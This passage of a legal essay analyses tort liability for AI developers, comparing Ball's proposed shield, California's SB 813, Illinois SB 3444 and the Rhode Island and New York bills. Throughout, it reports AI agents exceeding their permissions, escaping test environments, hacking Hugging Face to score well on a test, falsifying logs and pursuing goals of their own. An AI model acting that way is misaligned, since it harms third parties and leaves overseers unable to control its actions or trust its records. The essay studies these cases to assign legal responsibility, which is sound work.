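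The example exaggerates what negligence law requires, since the seller would be liable only for failing to take reasonable care. Ball's more realistic worry is that judges and juries with no expertise in AI would decide what reasonable care means.

The comparison with platforms also explains why Ball's liability shield does not cover a developer's own use of its model. An electricity company is not liable when a customer misuses electricity, but it can be liable when its own badly maintained power line starts a fire. Ball's first AI example is a model that gets out of its secure environment while OpenAI is testing it for autonomy, and begins defrauding people online. He writes that few people would dispute that OpenAI could and probably should be liable. His second is a model that a developer is using internally when it "exfiltrates itself", or copies itself out of its secure environment,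 and commits torts against third parties.

Ball published these examples more than a year before the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in also involved first-party use, so his liability shield would not have protected OpenAI.

One of his alternatives is less clear about first-party use. He suggests lawmakers could replace the full shield with a rebuttable presumption against "all" tort claims, so a court would assume the developer had been careful unless the evidence showed otherwise. If "all" includes claims over first-party use, an outsider harmed by an escape would be worse off under this weaker shield than under the full one.

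### Control, evidence and someone else to blame

Ball treats the distinction between customer misuse and a developer's own use as nearly self-evident, but some of the differences between the two support it less than they seem to.

OpenAI had a great deal of control over its July evaluation, which it designed and could stop at any time. A developer has less control over misuse of a commercial model, because the customer chooses what to ask. The developer can still refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious activity and close the customer's account.

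A developer loses most of that control when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because anyone can then run the model and remove its safeguards. Ball objects that liability for misuse would amount to strict liability for developers of these open models, because a claimant could always argue that keeping the weights private would have been safer.

A developer may supervise everyday internal use less closely than a planned test, but it still chooses the model's task and tools. For example, when Claude took vote data from a Georgia state website, it was working on Anthropic's own project and no customer was involved.

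Evidence is also harder for outsiders to get after an escape than after customer misuse. When a customer commits a crime, police can examine the customer's phone and interview witnesses, and a criminal trial may make much of the evidence public. After an escape, the developer holds most of the records, and the victim may not know that anything happened. Services Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion only because OpenAI emailed it. Claimants can demand a developer's internal records in a lawsuit, so a liability shield for first-party use would remove one of the few ways outsiders can check the developer's account. Ball's certifiers might see some of those records in their yearly audits, but his plan gives victims no right to see them.

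The best reason for Ball's distinction is that customer misuse involves a human wrongdoer other than the developer. If a liability shield protects the developer, the victim can still sue the customer, though that right may be worth little because many criminals could not pay the damages. But if a model escapes during the developer's own use, there is no customer to sue, so a shield would leave the outsider with no defendant unless a contractor had also been careless.

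This difference also answers one of Ball's complaints about tort law, that claimants tend to sue the richest company rather than the one most at fault. He mentions Manus, a Chinese startup's agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If the startup had deployed it carelessly, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue. When a developer runs its own model, the company with the money is also the one that ran it.

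### What contracts change

A developer can have customers accept terms of use that forbid misuse and require them to reimburse it for claims by outsiders. It can also charge more for risky uses or refuse to serve some customers. When the developer uses the model itself, it has none of these options because there is no customer.

An outsider has signed no contract, whether the harm comes from the developer's own use or from a customer's misuse. The customer's contract affects only whether the developer can recover money from the customer after paying the outsider, and a promise to reimburse the developer is worthless if the customer can't pay. Contracts are therefore a poor reason to deny the outsider's claim. They may even be a reason not to shield developers from liability for customer misuse, since a developer that can set prices and choose its customers already has ways to manage the cost.

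### Why product liability usually needs a sale

Modern American product liability developed around companies that sell things. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power* (1963), a power tool that a man's wife had given him threw a piece of wood at his head. California's Supreme Court made manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products they place on the market. The American Law Institute, which writes the Restatement of Torts, approved a similar rule for sellers in 1964, and Ball notes that most states followed within a few years. The current Restatement also covers other commercial distribution, such as renting out a product, but the company must still supply the product to someone.

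Courts have given several reasons for focusing on sellers. Buyers rely on the manufacturer and usually cannot inspect a product for hidden defects. Sellers profit from the product and can spread the cost of accidents across all their customers by raising the price slightly.

An outsider can bring a product liability claim without having bought the product. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's Supreme Court allowed bystanders to sue over a defective car, reasoning that they have even less chance than buyers to inspect it. But the manufacturer or another seller must have supplied the product to someone. Suppose a bakery builds an oven for its own kitchen, and the oven explodes and damages the shop next door. The shop's owner could sue the bakery for negligence but would struggle to bring a product liability claim, because the bakery never supplied the oven to anyone.

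OpenAI did not sell the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, so Hugging Face would have difficulty bringing a product liability claim over it. OpenAI does sell the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, but a claim over Sol would also be difficult because OpenAI was running it itself, without the usual safeguards. Similarly, if a carmaker's engineer disconnects the brakes of an ordinary car for a test and it rolls into a nearby house, the homeowner's complaint is about the test, not the cars the company sells.

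A developer that gives a few paying customers early access to a model is probably distributing it commercially, even though the public cannot buy it. Lending an unreleased model to a testing contractor is less likely to count as commercial distribution, because the contractor is providing a service to the developer rather than acquiring the model for its own use. No court is known to have decided either point for AI models.

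A claim can be harder to prove without product liability. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a California claimant who shows that a product's design caused an injury can require the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A person harmed by an unreleased model must instead prove that the developer was careless. This is odd, because a developer may run its unreleased models with fewer safeguards than the models it sells.

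But product liability generally excludes purely financial loss, so Hugging Face's main problem would still be showing that the agents had damaged its property.

### The Florida State University suits

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Survivors and victims' families have sued OpenAI over his use of ChatGPT, and their suits are one of the clearest tests so far of liability for customer misuse. Field (2026) reports that OpenAI asked a federal court in October 2026 to dismiss three of the suits. It argued that AI chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one. The claimants amended their complaints, and in late November OpenAI again asked for dismissal, arguing that established law does not recognise their claims, according to Mathur-Ashton.

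OpenAI's argument about crime is fairly strong if ChatGPT supplied only facts the gunman could easily have found elsewhere. Courts do not usually require people to prevent a stranger's crime. The claimants could cite the duty to guard anthrax in *United States v. Stevens*, but a laboratory has good reason to keep anthrax from outsiders, whereas millions of people use ChatGPT for ordinary purposes. OpenAI's position would be weaker if the chatbot encouraged the gunman or if the company ignored clear signs of his plans.

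Ball's shield would protect a certified developer from these tort claims unless the developer had been at least grossly negligent or deceitful. Without a shield, the claimants can try to show ordinary negligence.

The argument about a user's crime would not help OpenAI against Hugging Face, because no user committed the July break-in. OpenAI would have to blame its own AI agents, and California's section 1714.46 bars it from using their autonomy as a defence.

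OpenAI could cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) to argue that ChatGPT is not a product. Two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, although it distinguished technical tools such as pilots' charts and suggested that software might be one. The claimants could cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over defects in a chatbot app, but not over the ideas the app expressed.

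The distinction is hard to apply when a chatbot's main function is to produce words. In its case against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's Office calls ChatGPT a product that OpenAI supplies and distributes, but also says chatbots provide "an online service". The state can use both descriptions because it relies on consumer protection law and public nuisance, neither of which requires a product.

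A ruling on this question would matter a great deal to people harmed by ChatGPT's users, but much less to outsiders harmed by unreleased models. Even if software is a product, those outsiders would still have to show that the developer supplied it to someone. They also would not face the same dispute over information, because an agent that breaks into a server does more than express ideas.

### The hacked fitness booking

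In the Australian fitness class case, a customer was running the agent that allegedly hacked the booking system to take someone else's place, Axios reported. This was not the developer's own use, and it does not seem to have been customer misuse either, since the customer apparently never asked for a hack.

The person who lost the place could claim almost nothing. But suppose the agent had also erased the gym's customer records, and restoring them cost $200,000. The gym could sue the man if he had watched the agent break in and let it continue, or if he knew it had done similar things before. If he had no warning, he was probably not careless.

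The gym could turn next to the companies behind the agent. Axios notes that a court could divide responsibility among the model's developer, the cloud provider, the company that built the agent and the user. The company that built the agent might deserve most of the blame if it gave the agent hacking tools it did not need, but the model's developer would be the better target if the model resorted to hacking because of how it was trained. Anat Lior told Axios that frontier laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that hosts and deployers may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

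Unlike Hugging Face, the gym could at least argue for product liability, because someone supplied the agent to the man. The gym might also learn what the agent did from its own server records, and the man could hand over the instructions he gave it.

It is unclear whether Ball's shield would apply. His plan protects developers from claims over "user misuse" and preserves claims over "first-party" use, but this was not clearly either. If misuse means that the customer sought something wrongful, the gym could still sue the developer. If it means anything that goes wrong while a customer is using the model, the gym could sue only the customer, who had done nothing careless, or perhaps a company that had built the agent. That would be nearly as bad for the gym as a shield for first-party use. A statute based on Ball's plan should therefore protect the developer only when the customer sought a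 wrongful result or ignored a danger he knew about.

### How California dropped its shield

California considered a much wider shield in SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in its AI form in March 2025. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, although he wrote his paper in a personal capacity. Under the original version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the state's Attorney General would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct.

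This defence applied to any personal injury or property damage "caused by" a certified model, whereas Ball's shield was limited to customer misuse. It would therefore have covered harm from a model that acted on its own. The bill required each certifier to have a plan for dealing with "model autonomy and exfiltration", but if that plan failed, an injured outsider could not have recovered damages for the developer's carelessness.

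A research model that never left its developer would probably not have had a certificate, because the bill defined developers by reference to models deployed in California. A commercial model such as GPT-5.6 Sol might have had one. Hugging Face probably cannot recover its cleanup costs in negligence without showing that the agents damaged its property, and a certificate would have blocked a claim for property damage.

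After criticism from the committee, McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analysed that version in May. The presumption still covered escapes, but a claimant could overcome it with contrary evidence. OpenAI's own account of the warning signs in May and June 2026 might well have been enough to overcome it.

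McNerney then removed the presumption too. By January 2026 he had rebuilt the bill around a state commission and independent verifiers, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that amendments removed the liability provisions and later the commission.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no liability shield. In a lawsuit over harm from the "development, modification, or use" of AI, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. The quoted phrase covers a developer's own tests and closely matches the wording of section 1714.46.

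The evidence rule probably changes little. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in 2025 that companies could already use compliance with good standards to argue that they had been careful. The statute doesn't require developers to be audited, and failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make them liable. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, says the statute takes effect in January 2027, but the state has until January 2028 to set the requirements for verifiers.

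When audits become available, courts will need to look at what each one examined. An audit of the filters in a commercial chatbot would be weak evidence that the developer was careful when it ran a hacking test with those filters switched off. An audit that checked the test network for routes to the internet would be much more useful.

### A shield for the largest harms in Illinois

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would shield developers from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. PPC Land reports that State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it on 4 February 2026. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a WIRED report that OpenAI supported the bill.

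To qualify for the bill's liability shield, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must meet requirements for safety protocols and transparency reports. According to BillTrack50, it could meet these requirements by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing, according to The New American's *OpenAI Backs Bill Shielding AI Firms From Liability in Mass-harm Scenarios*.

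The bill's central sentence does not mention customers or misuse. Read literally, it would protect a developer whose own model escaped and caused a catastrophe, even if the developer had been grossly negligent. It would not have protected OpenAI in July, because the harm to Hugging Face was far too small for the protection to apply.

The threshold creates a strange incentive, because a careless developer whose model escaped could owe the full amount for $900 million of property damage but nothing for $1.1 billion. Ball suggests almost the opposite as a possible compromise. Developers would have full protection when customer misuse does less than, say, $500 million of property damage, and weaker protection or none above that. This makes more sense, because developers should have the most to lose from the worst accidents.

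The table compares four texts. It assumes that a developer's ordinary carelessness has caused property damage, that the claimant would win without a shield, and that the developer has met every condition for protection.

| Harm | Ball's full shield | SB 813 as first proposed | SB 813 as signed | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer misuse, $10m | Protected | Protected | Liable | Liable |
| Escape, $10m | Liable | Protected | Liable | Liable |
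| Customer misuse, $2bn | Protected | Protected | Liable | Protected |
| Escape, $2bn | Liable | Protected | Liable | Protected |

SB 3444 is not known to have passed, and experts told Fortune (2026) in April that it was unlikely to. Anthropic backed a competing bill, SB 3261, which would cover first-party use because it would require developers to report catastrophic risks from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of their models.

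Illinois lawmakers instead passed SB 315, with support from both companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes SB 315 as requiring the largest developers to plan for risks from internal use and to hire independent auditors every year. The committee's summary mentions no liability shield. At the start of July, the governor was expected to sign the bill.

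### Whether any shield is a good idea

Supporters of a shield think it would persuade developers to accept outside supervision that lawmakers might otherwise fail to impose. A group of academics and civil society experts told the California committee that independent certifiers could adapt to new technology faster than traditional government agencies. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, praised the original bill in *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* for offering predictability without heavy-handed regulation, but warned against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify compliance.

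Ball adds that tort litigation is unpredictable. Most cases settle or are dismissed, so courts set few precedents, and juries can award very different sums for similar injuries. He fears that a single bad ruling could set American AI development back by months while China catches up. This concern applies to escapes as well as misuse, but a developer can reduce its risk from escapes by running its tests more carefully, while it has less control over what millions of customers do.

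The California committee was more worried that a shield would weaken safety. A certified developer would have little financial reason to look for new dangers or do more than its certifier required, and certifiers competing for business might lower their standards. Its example was a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. Under the original bill, the family of a pedestrian killed by one of those cars could not have sued the company or the developer for negligence.

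Fathom also had an interest in the outcome, since it hoped to become a certifier. Some of the industry that stood to benefit from the bill opposed it too. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were too vague, and the trade group TechNet preferred to rely on established standards bodies.

Certification could still be useful without shielding developers from all liability. It might help a careful developer defend a negligence claim and reassure its customers, as Ball himself expects. If lawmakers think developers need a stronger incentive to seek certification, protection against claims over customer misuse would provide one without limiting the claims of outsiders harmed by an escape.

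Ball also criticises tort law because too much of the money goes to lawyers and administration. He cites estimates that victims receive about 50% of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with 85% under the federal programme that compensates people injured by vaccines. This is a good argument for a compensation fund, but Ball's plan does not include one. If his shield applied and the customer could not pay, the victim would receive nothing.

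## Bills that treat the model's conduct like an employee's

Bills in Rhode Island and New York would increase developers' liability by making a developer pay when its model does something that would be a tort or a crime if a human did it. This resembles an employer's vicarious liability for its employees, but the bills would also cover some cases that the employer rule leaves out.

### Why employers pay, and for which acts

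If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the employer pays even if it checked his record and trained him well. Courts reason that accidents are a normal cost of running a delivery business, so the company that earns the profits should pay for them. The employer can also buy insurance or raise its prices slightly, whereas the driver probably could not afford to pay for a serious injury.

An employer is liable for an employee's torts only if they fall within the scope of the job, but it cannot narrow that scope just by forbidding bad conduct. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a driver pulled across the road to block a rival company's bus and overturned it, despite his employer's written orders not to obstruct other buses. An English court still held that the company could be liable, because a driver who blocks a rival to win passengers is doing his job, though improperly.

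Weil uses a nightclub to illustrate the limit of an employer's liability. The club is liable if its bouncer is too rough at the door and breaks a patron's arm, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Lawyers call a minor departure from the job a "detour" and a complete one a "frolic", and an employer is liable for harm done during a detour but not during a frolic.

Courts disagree about how much the employee's motive matters. The Restatement of Agency treats an act as outside the job if the employee did not intend it to serve the employer at all. California does not require that intent, but the tort must have grown out of the work. In *Carr v. Wm. C. Crowell Co.* (1946), California's Supreme Court held a building contractor liable for an employee who threw a hammer at another firm's worker in a quarrel about the job. In *Lisa M. v. Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital* (1995),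 the same court held that a hospital was not vicariously liable for a technician who sexually assaulted a patient after an ultrasound examination.

### Why the rule does not reach models

The Restatement of Agency treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. A model is neither an employee nor a legal person that can commit a tort.

Weil argues that if the law imposed tort duties on AI systems, OpenAI would probably be liable for the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents used unlawful means, but they were pursuing the high score OpenAI had asked for. Although OpenAI's written rules for its models forbade such conduct, *Limpus* suggests that this would not excuse the company.

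A serious weakness of the employer rule is that it might excuse the developer in the most dangerous case, when a model pursues a goal that it acquired in training and that its developer never intended. Weil thinks the developer would probably not be liable, because the model would be acting on its own agenda, like the bouncer who attacks his rival. Such a model may hide its goals and resist correction, so it could do far more damage than one that cheats on a test.

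California's broader test might keep some of these cases within the rule. A claimant could argue that unintended goals are a known hazard of training advanced models, much as quarrels are a known hazard of building sites. But the developer could cite *Lisa M.* and argue that the model's goal was unrelated to its assigned work.

### What the bills would change

Weil describes the two states' bills as resting on the principle that someone should be liable when an AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it. On this principle, the developer should pay if neither the user nor an intermediary was at fault. Weil supports this approach and endorsed an earlier Rhode Island bill in the Rhode Island General Assembly's press release *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025). In the same release, Senator Victoria Gu described the problem as accidental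 harm, in which a system does something "that the user never intended".

The current Rhode Island text is Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), which Representative Lauren Carson and three colleagues introduced on 27 February 2026. It would make developers liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised". A court would work through four steps:

1. The AI system's conduct must have caused the injury, and the link must not be too remote.
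2. The conduct must be something that would amount to negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if "an adult human of sound mind" had done it.
3. The conduct must not have been intended by the user, or have resulted from the user's carelessness. The same applies to any intermediary that modified the system, for example by training it further or by "scaffolding" it, which means building software around it that gives it tools.
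4. The developer pays unless it proves one of two defences.

If the user or an intermediary was at fault at the third step, the bill does not make the developer pay. The outsider would have to use existing law to sue whoever was at fault, and could still sue the developer for its own negligence. The bill does not cover defamation.

One defence applies if the model met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. The other applies to a "capabilities failure", in which the model performs worse than its user expected but does nothing that would be a tort or crime for a human. For example, missing a tumour on a scan is a capabilities failure if a careful radiologist could have missed it too.

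New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), bill A 8833, has the same structure but differs in important details.

| | New York's A 8833 | Rhode Island's H 8052 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations costing over $100 million | Any AI system |
| Who counts as a developer | Whoever first trained the model | Also anyone who fine-tunes a model, meaning trains it further |
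| Who can claim | Only those who were not using the model | Anyone injured |
| When a user or intermediary displaces the developer | They intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | They intended the conduct or caused it through carelessness |
| What a defence defeats | Only strict liability | All liability, including for negligence |

The last difference could make H 8052 worse for some outsiders than current law. Suppose the laboratory tells its model that every computer it can reach belongs to the exercise, but an engineer has carelessly left a connection to the internet open. The model attacks the accounting firm's server and wipes some of its data, as a careful human tester given the same information would have done. Because the model met the human standard, the laboratory would have what the bill calls an "absolute defense", even against a claim that its engineer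 was careless. New York's version would still allow that negligence claim. In a real case, Anthropic's models attacked companies after receiving a similar false assurance.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. A Rhode Island committee recommended holding H 8052 for further study on 26 March 2026, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026). Committees did the same in 2025 with an earlier House version, H 5224, and its Senate companion, S 358, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025) and *SB 358* (2025). Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the New York bill in June 2025. It went back to the Assembly's science and technology committee on 7 January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025). The New York State Assembly's *A08833 Summary* lists one co-sponsor and no matching Senate bill.

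### Three cases under the employer rule and the bills

The table compares the bills with the employer rule, assuming for the comparison that a court applied that rule to models.

| Case | Employer rule | Both bills |
|---|---|---|
| An agent hacks an outsider to score well on its developer's test | Developer probably pays | Developer pays, if the developer does not count as the "user" |
| A model hacks an outsider for a goal of its own | Developer probably does not pay | Developer pays, on the same condition |
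| A customer tells a model to hack an outsider | Customer pays for ordering it | Customer pays under existing law, and the bills add nothing |

The bills treat the first two cases alike because liability does not depend on why the model acted or whether it was doing its job, which closes the gap that Weil identifies. A developer would also struggle to use the defence about human care in the second case, since a model pursuing its own goal is not performing a function that has a human standard.

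In the third case, the customer is like a manager who orders an employee to break into a competitor's office. The manager is liable for giving the order. A developer that carelessly ignored signs of the customer's plan could still face a negligence claim, but neither bill would make that claim easier.

The bills help most when the user is innocent, as in the hacked fitness booking. If the customer's agent had erased the gym's records, the gym could recover its $200,000 from the model's developer without proving carelessness. But if the company that built the agent had carelessly given it hacking tools, the developer would no longer be strictly liable, even if the model's training was the main cause. If that company were insolvent, the gym would have to prove that the developer was careless too. Joint liability would be fairer, because the gym could collect from the developer and leave the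 developer to pursue the other company.

The same weakness affects tests that contractors help run. If a contractor built the test environment, the developer could argue that the contractor "scaffolded" the model, and that the contractor's mistake therefore releases the developer from strict liability.

### When the developer is also the user

When OpenAI ran its models on ExploitGym, it was both the developer and, in the ordinary sense of the word, the user. Neither bill specifies how it applies in that case. TechNet (2025) complained that Rhode Island's earlier bill did not define "user of the model". It was worried about companies that build on someone else's model, but the omission also leaves unclear whether a developer testing its own model counts as the user.

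Read literally, H 8052 would make OpenAI strictly liable only if OpenAI, as the user, had not been careless. If OpenAI had been careless, Hugging Face would have to sue for negligence, and that claim might fail because Hugging Face's losses were purely financial. OpenAI would therefore have a reason to prove that it had been careless. The New York bill leaves an even wider gap in strict liability, because it would not cover any conduct that OpenAI could reasonably have anticipated.

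A court would probably avoid these results by reading "user" to mean someone other than the developer, because the sponsors wanted to help victims who have no good claim against a user, not to reward careless developers. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by adding that a developer cannot rely on its own intent or carelessness as a user.

### How a court would find intent or carelessness in a model

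Many torts and crimes depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, so both bills include a rule for applying these requirements to a model. If a person who did similar things in similar circumstances would probably have had the required state of mind, the court presumes that the model had it too. The developer can try to persuade the judge or jury otherwise, but it may not argue that AI systems cannot have mental states.

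The presumption would be easy to apply to the attack on Hugging Face. A person who stole passwords and took control of another company's servers would know he was intruding, and some agents acknowledged in writing that the attack was outside their task. But LASST has no statute that lets it use the agents' knowledge against OpenAI.

It would be harder to apply to the Anthropic model that attacked a real company with the same name as a fictional target. A person who had been told that the whole network was simulated might honestly have believed it. Anthropic could use the model's logs to show that the model made the same mistake. The claimant would reply that the model discounted evidence that the network was real, which looks like recklessness or at least carelessness.

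Whether the model's conduct counts as intentional or careless could decide whether the outsider receives anything. If the conduct amounts only to negligence, the court must ask whether a careless human would have been liable, and negligence law usually does not cover purely financial loss. That question does not arise if the conduct amounts to a crime such as deliberate hacking. H 8052 covers "all injuries" without defining them, so the outsider might be able to recover the cost of an investigation. The New York bill requires harm that would count in an ordinary negligence claim, so developers could again argue that financial loss does not qualify.

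TechNet (2026) calls the presumption an "unworkable legal fiction" because models produce outputs from statistical patterns and do not intend anything. This objection is stronger against calling a model guilty than against compensating its victims. Courts already infer human intent from conduct because they can't observe it directly, and the bills use the same inference only to decide whether the developer must pay. Yet the comparison can mislead when a model fails in a way no person would. If a model deletes a database because of a garbled instruction that a person would have ignored, there may be no sensible answer to what a person would have been thinking.

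### Treating the model's acts as the company's own

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong from shortly after the break-in, proposes a simpler rule under which whoever deploys a model would be liable as if they had done what the model did. If the law required intent, the model's intent would be enough. OpenAI would therefore be treated as having hacked Hugging Face. Liability would fall on whoever runs the model, so Google would be responsible if it ran Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

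Holding the deployer responsible for a model's conduct, as an employer is for an employee's, avoids the problem of defining the user, because a developer that runs its own model plainly deploys it. It could also avoid the limits on recovering financial loss, since Hugging Face could treat OpenAI as a knowing intruder under section 502 and claim its investigation costs. But the rule would be less helpful when a contractor runs the test, because the contractor might then count as the deployer. A developer could therefore move its most dangerous tests to a small company with few assets.

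The proposal also covers criminal liability, which drew most of the criticism in the comments below the post. One critic accepts that a dog's owner should pay for stitches but finds it absurd to treat the owner as having bitten the victim. Another points out that prosecutors would be unlikely to charge OpenAI if a human employee had carried out the same attack. The post relies on corporate criminal liability, which usually requires the employee to have acted at least partly to benefit the company. If courts applied that requirement to models, the liability gap for models with their own goals would reappear.

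Treating the model's intent as the company's could also expose the company to punitive damages even if no human there acted maliciously. Even for employees, California normally makes an employer pay punitive damages only if a senior person was personally at fault, for example by approving the conduct or knowingly keeping on a dangerous worker. The Rhode Island and New York bills are more measured, because they use the model's presumed intent to classify its conduct without attributing that intent to the developer.

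Some participants preferred civil liability that doesn't depend on intent. One argued that under negligence law, companies may avoid studying their models' risks in case the results become evidence against them. Strict liability reduces this problem, since a developer that must pay whether or not it knew of the risk gains less by staying ignorant.

### Yao's approach based on control and shared plans

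In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) keeps fault central to most cases and asks when a model departed from the plan it shared with its user. The paper draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of joint action. When two people paint a house together, each intends to do it with the other, fits their own work around the other's and adjusts as the job proceeds. Yao uses this account to locate the point where cooperation between a person and a model broke down, without claiming that models really share plans in this way.

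Yao proposes that courts examine the harmful step in the model's logs and ask four questions. Did a human set an overall goal? Do the recorded steps show that the harmful act was an ordinary means to that goal? Was the act within the model's permissions? Did the model cross a high-risk boundary, such as affecting a third party, without asking for confirmation?

If an agent pursues its assigned goal by unauthorised means, Yao applies the control test that courts use for independent contractors. In one example, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and it agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) while he slept. He would not automatically be responsible for this, because he did not control how the agent pursued the goal. The developer or deployer might be responsible for letting the agent make large financial commitments without a spending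 limit or his approval.

If the model substituted a new goal, Yao treats its conduct as a frolic. The user is then no longer responsible, and the developer becomes strictly liable for a defective product because it designed a model that could do this.

Weil and Yao therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same rule about frolics. Weil compares the developer to the employer, so a frolic may excuse the developer. Yao compares the user to the employer, so a frolic excuses the user and leaves the developer liable. Yao's approach sensibly divides responsibility between a customer and a developer, but it works poorly when they are the same company. If OpenAI's unreleased model pursued its own goal, OpenAI would be excused as the user. Product liability would probably not apply either, because OpenAI had not supplied the model to anyone, so an outsider might have only a negligence claim.

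Judged by Yao's questions, most of the attack on Hugging Face looks like an unauthorised way to pursue the assigned goal of passing the test. The agents exceeded their permissions and affected a third party without asking anyone. The agents that risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group are harder to classify, because they may have adopted a new goal.

The paper also proposes a standard of care for developers, under which an agent should get confirmation before high-risk actions, disclose its uncertainty, check regularly that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and leave records that nobody can alter without detection. These precautions are useful for a negligence claim, but nobody could approve every risky step taken by tens of thousands of agents running overnight. Blocking every connection outside the test would be more practical. Yao concedes that users may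 get used to approving requests without reading them, and that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions.

Yao's proposal on records would help outsiders more directly. If a company's logs are missing or selective, courts could draw conclusions against the company or make it prove its case. An outsider would then not lose merely because the company failed to record what its model did.

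### Human standards, small developers and the limits of a task

TechNet argues that a general-purpose model has no established human standard of care because it does so many things. The bills partly address this objection by basing the comparison on what the model was doing when it caused the harm. A model testing computer security can be compared with a human security tester, who attacks only the targets a client has agreed to. The objection is stronger for work that no human does. Hundreds of agents divided the attack on Hugging Face among themselves, and a court might have to compare them with a group of conspirators instead of one careless employee.

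TechNet also claims that holding developers liable regardless of how careful they were would remove their incentive to invest in safety. That is unconvincing, because a developer that must pay for the harm an escaped model causes saves money by preventing escapes.

The cost to small developers is a better objection to H 8052. The bill counts anyone who fine-tunes a model as a developer, however little they spend. PRA Group, which buys and collects debts, complains in its *Memorandum in Opposition to Rhode Island HB 8052* (2026) that the bill would cover businesses lawmakers probably did not have in mind. Suppose a start-up spends $20,000 adapting a free model to check medical bills, and the model breaks into a hospital's database and does $5 million of damage. The start-up could owe the whole amount even if it had been careful, and would probably go bankrupt.

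Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) avoided this by using the same size threshold as New York for new models. It counted companies that fine-tuned those models as developers only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) opposed the bill too, citing a medical billing start-up founded by two Brown University students, but admitted that the start-up fell below the threshold. The concern was more realistic when the Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) used the example again, because the threshold was gone.

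Restoring a threshold would protect small businesses without excusing the laboratories whose models escaped in 2026, as long as lawmakers set it low enough to cover research models. The coalition's other main argument is that whoever controls a step in a model's development should be responsible for that step. This may be a reason not to hold a developer liable when a customer modifies its model, but it supports liability when the developer runs the model itself.

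Deciding where a task ends is mainly a problem under the employer rule and Yao's approach. OpenAI could describe the agents' job narrowly, as using a particular flaw to retrieve a flag, while Hugging Face would describe it as getting the highest score possible. Both descriptions are fair, and the result might depend on which one the court chose. The court would also have to decide what the model was trying to achieve, using logs that the developer holds and that the agents in this case sometimes falsified. Under the bills, a court might still need to examine what the model knew, but the outsider would not have to prove whose goal it was pursuing.

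## Strict liability for dangerous things that escape

The bills in Rhode Island and New York would make developers liable without proof of carelessness, but neither state has enacted one. A court could reach a similar result under existing law by deciding that running an advanced model, like blasting or keeping tigers, is one of the few activities that carry strict liability.

### The reservoir and the virus

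In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held mill owners in Lancashire liable for flooding Fletcher's nearby coal mine, even though they had known of no danger. They had left the building of a reservoir to an engineer and a contractor, who carelessly built it over old mine shafts full of soil and rubbish. As the reservoir filled, water broke through the shafts and ran through disused tunnels into the mine.

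In Rylands v Fletcher (1868), the House of Lords adopted a rule that Justice Blackburn had stated in a lower court. Someone who, for his own purposes, brings onto his land anything likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". If it escapes, he is liable for the natural consequences, unless the claimant was to blame or, perhaps, the cause was an act of God. Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, so Fletcher would have had no claim if the water that flooded his mine had collected naturally on Rylands's land.

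Much of Blackburn's rule suits an escaped model. A laboratory brings the model onto its computers for its own purposes, and the model is harmless to strangers while it stays there. Under the rule, the laboratory could not excuse itself by blaming a contractor that left a connection open. But the English rule protects neighbouring land, and a model that sends commands from a data centre may not count as something escaping from land. The House of Lords also narrowed the rule in *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994) by requiring the damage to be foreseeable, as vLex's *The Rule in Rylands V Fletcher* explains.

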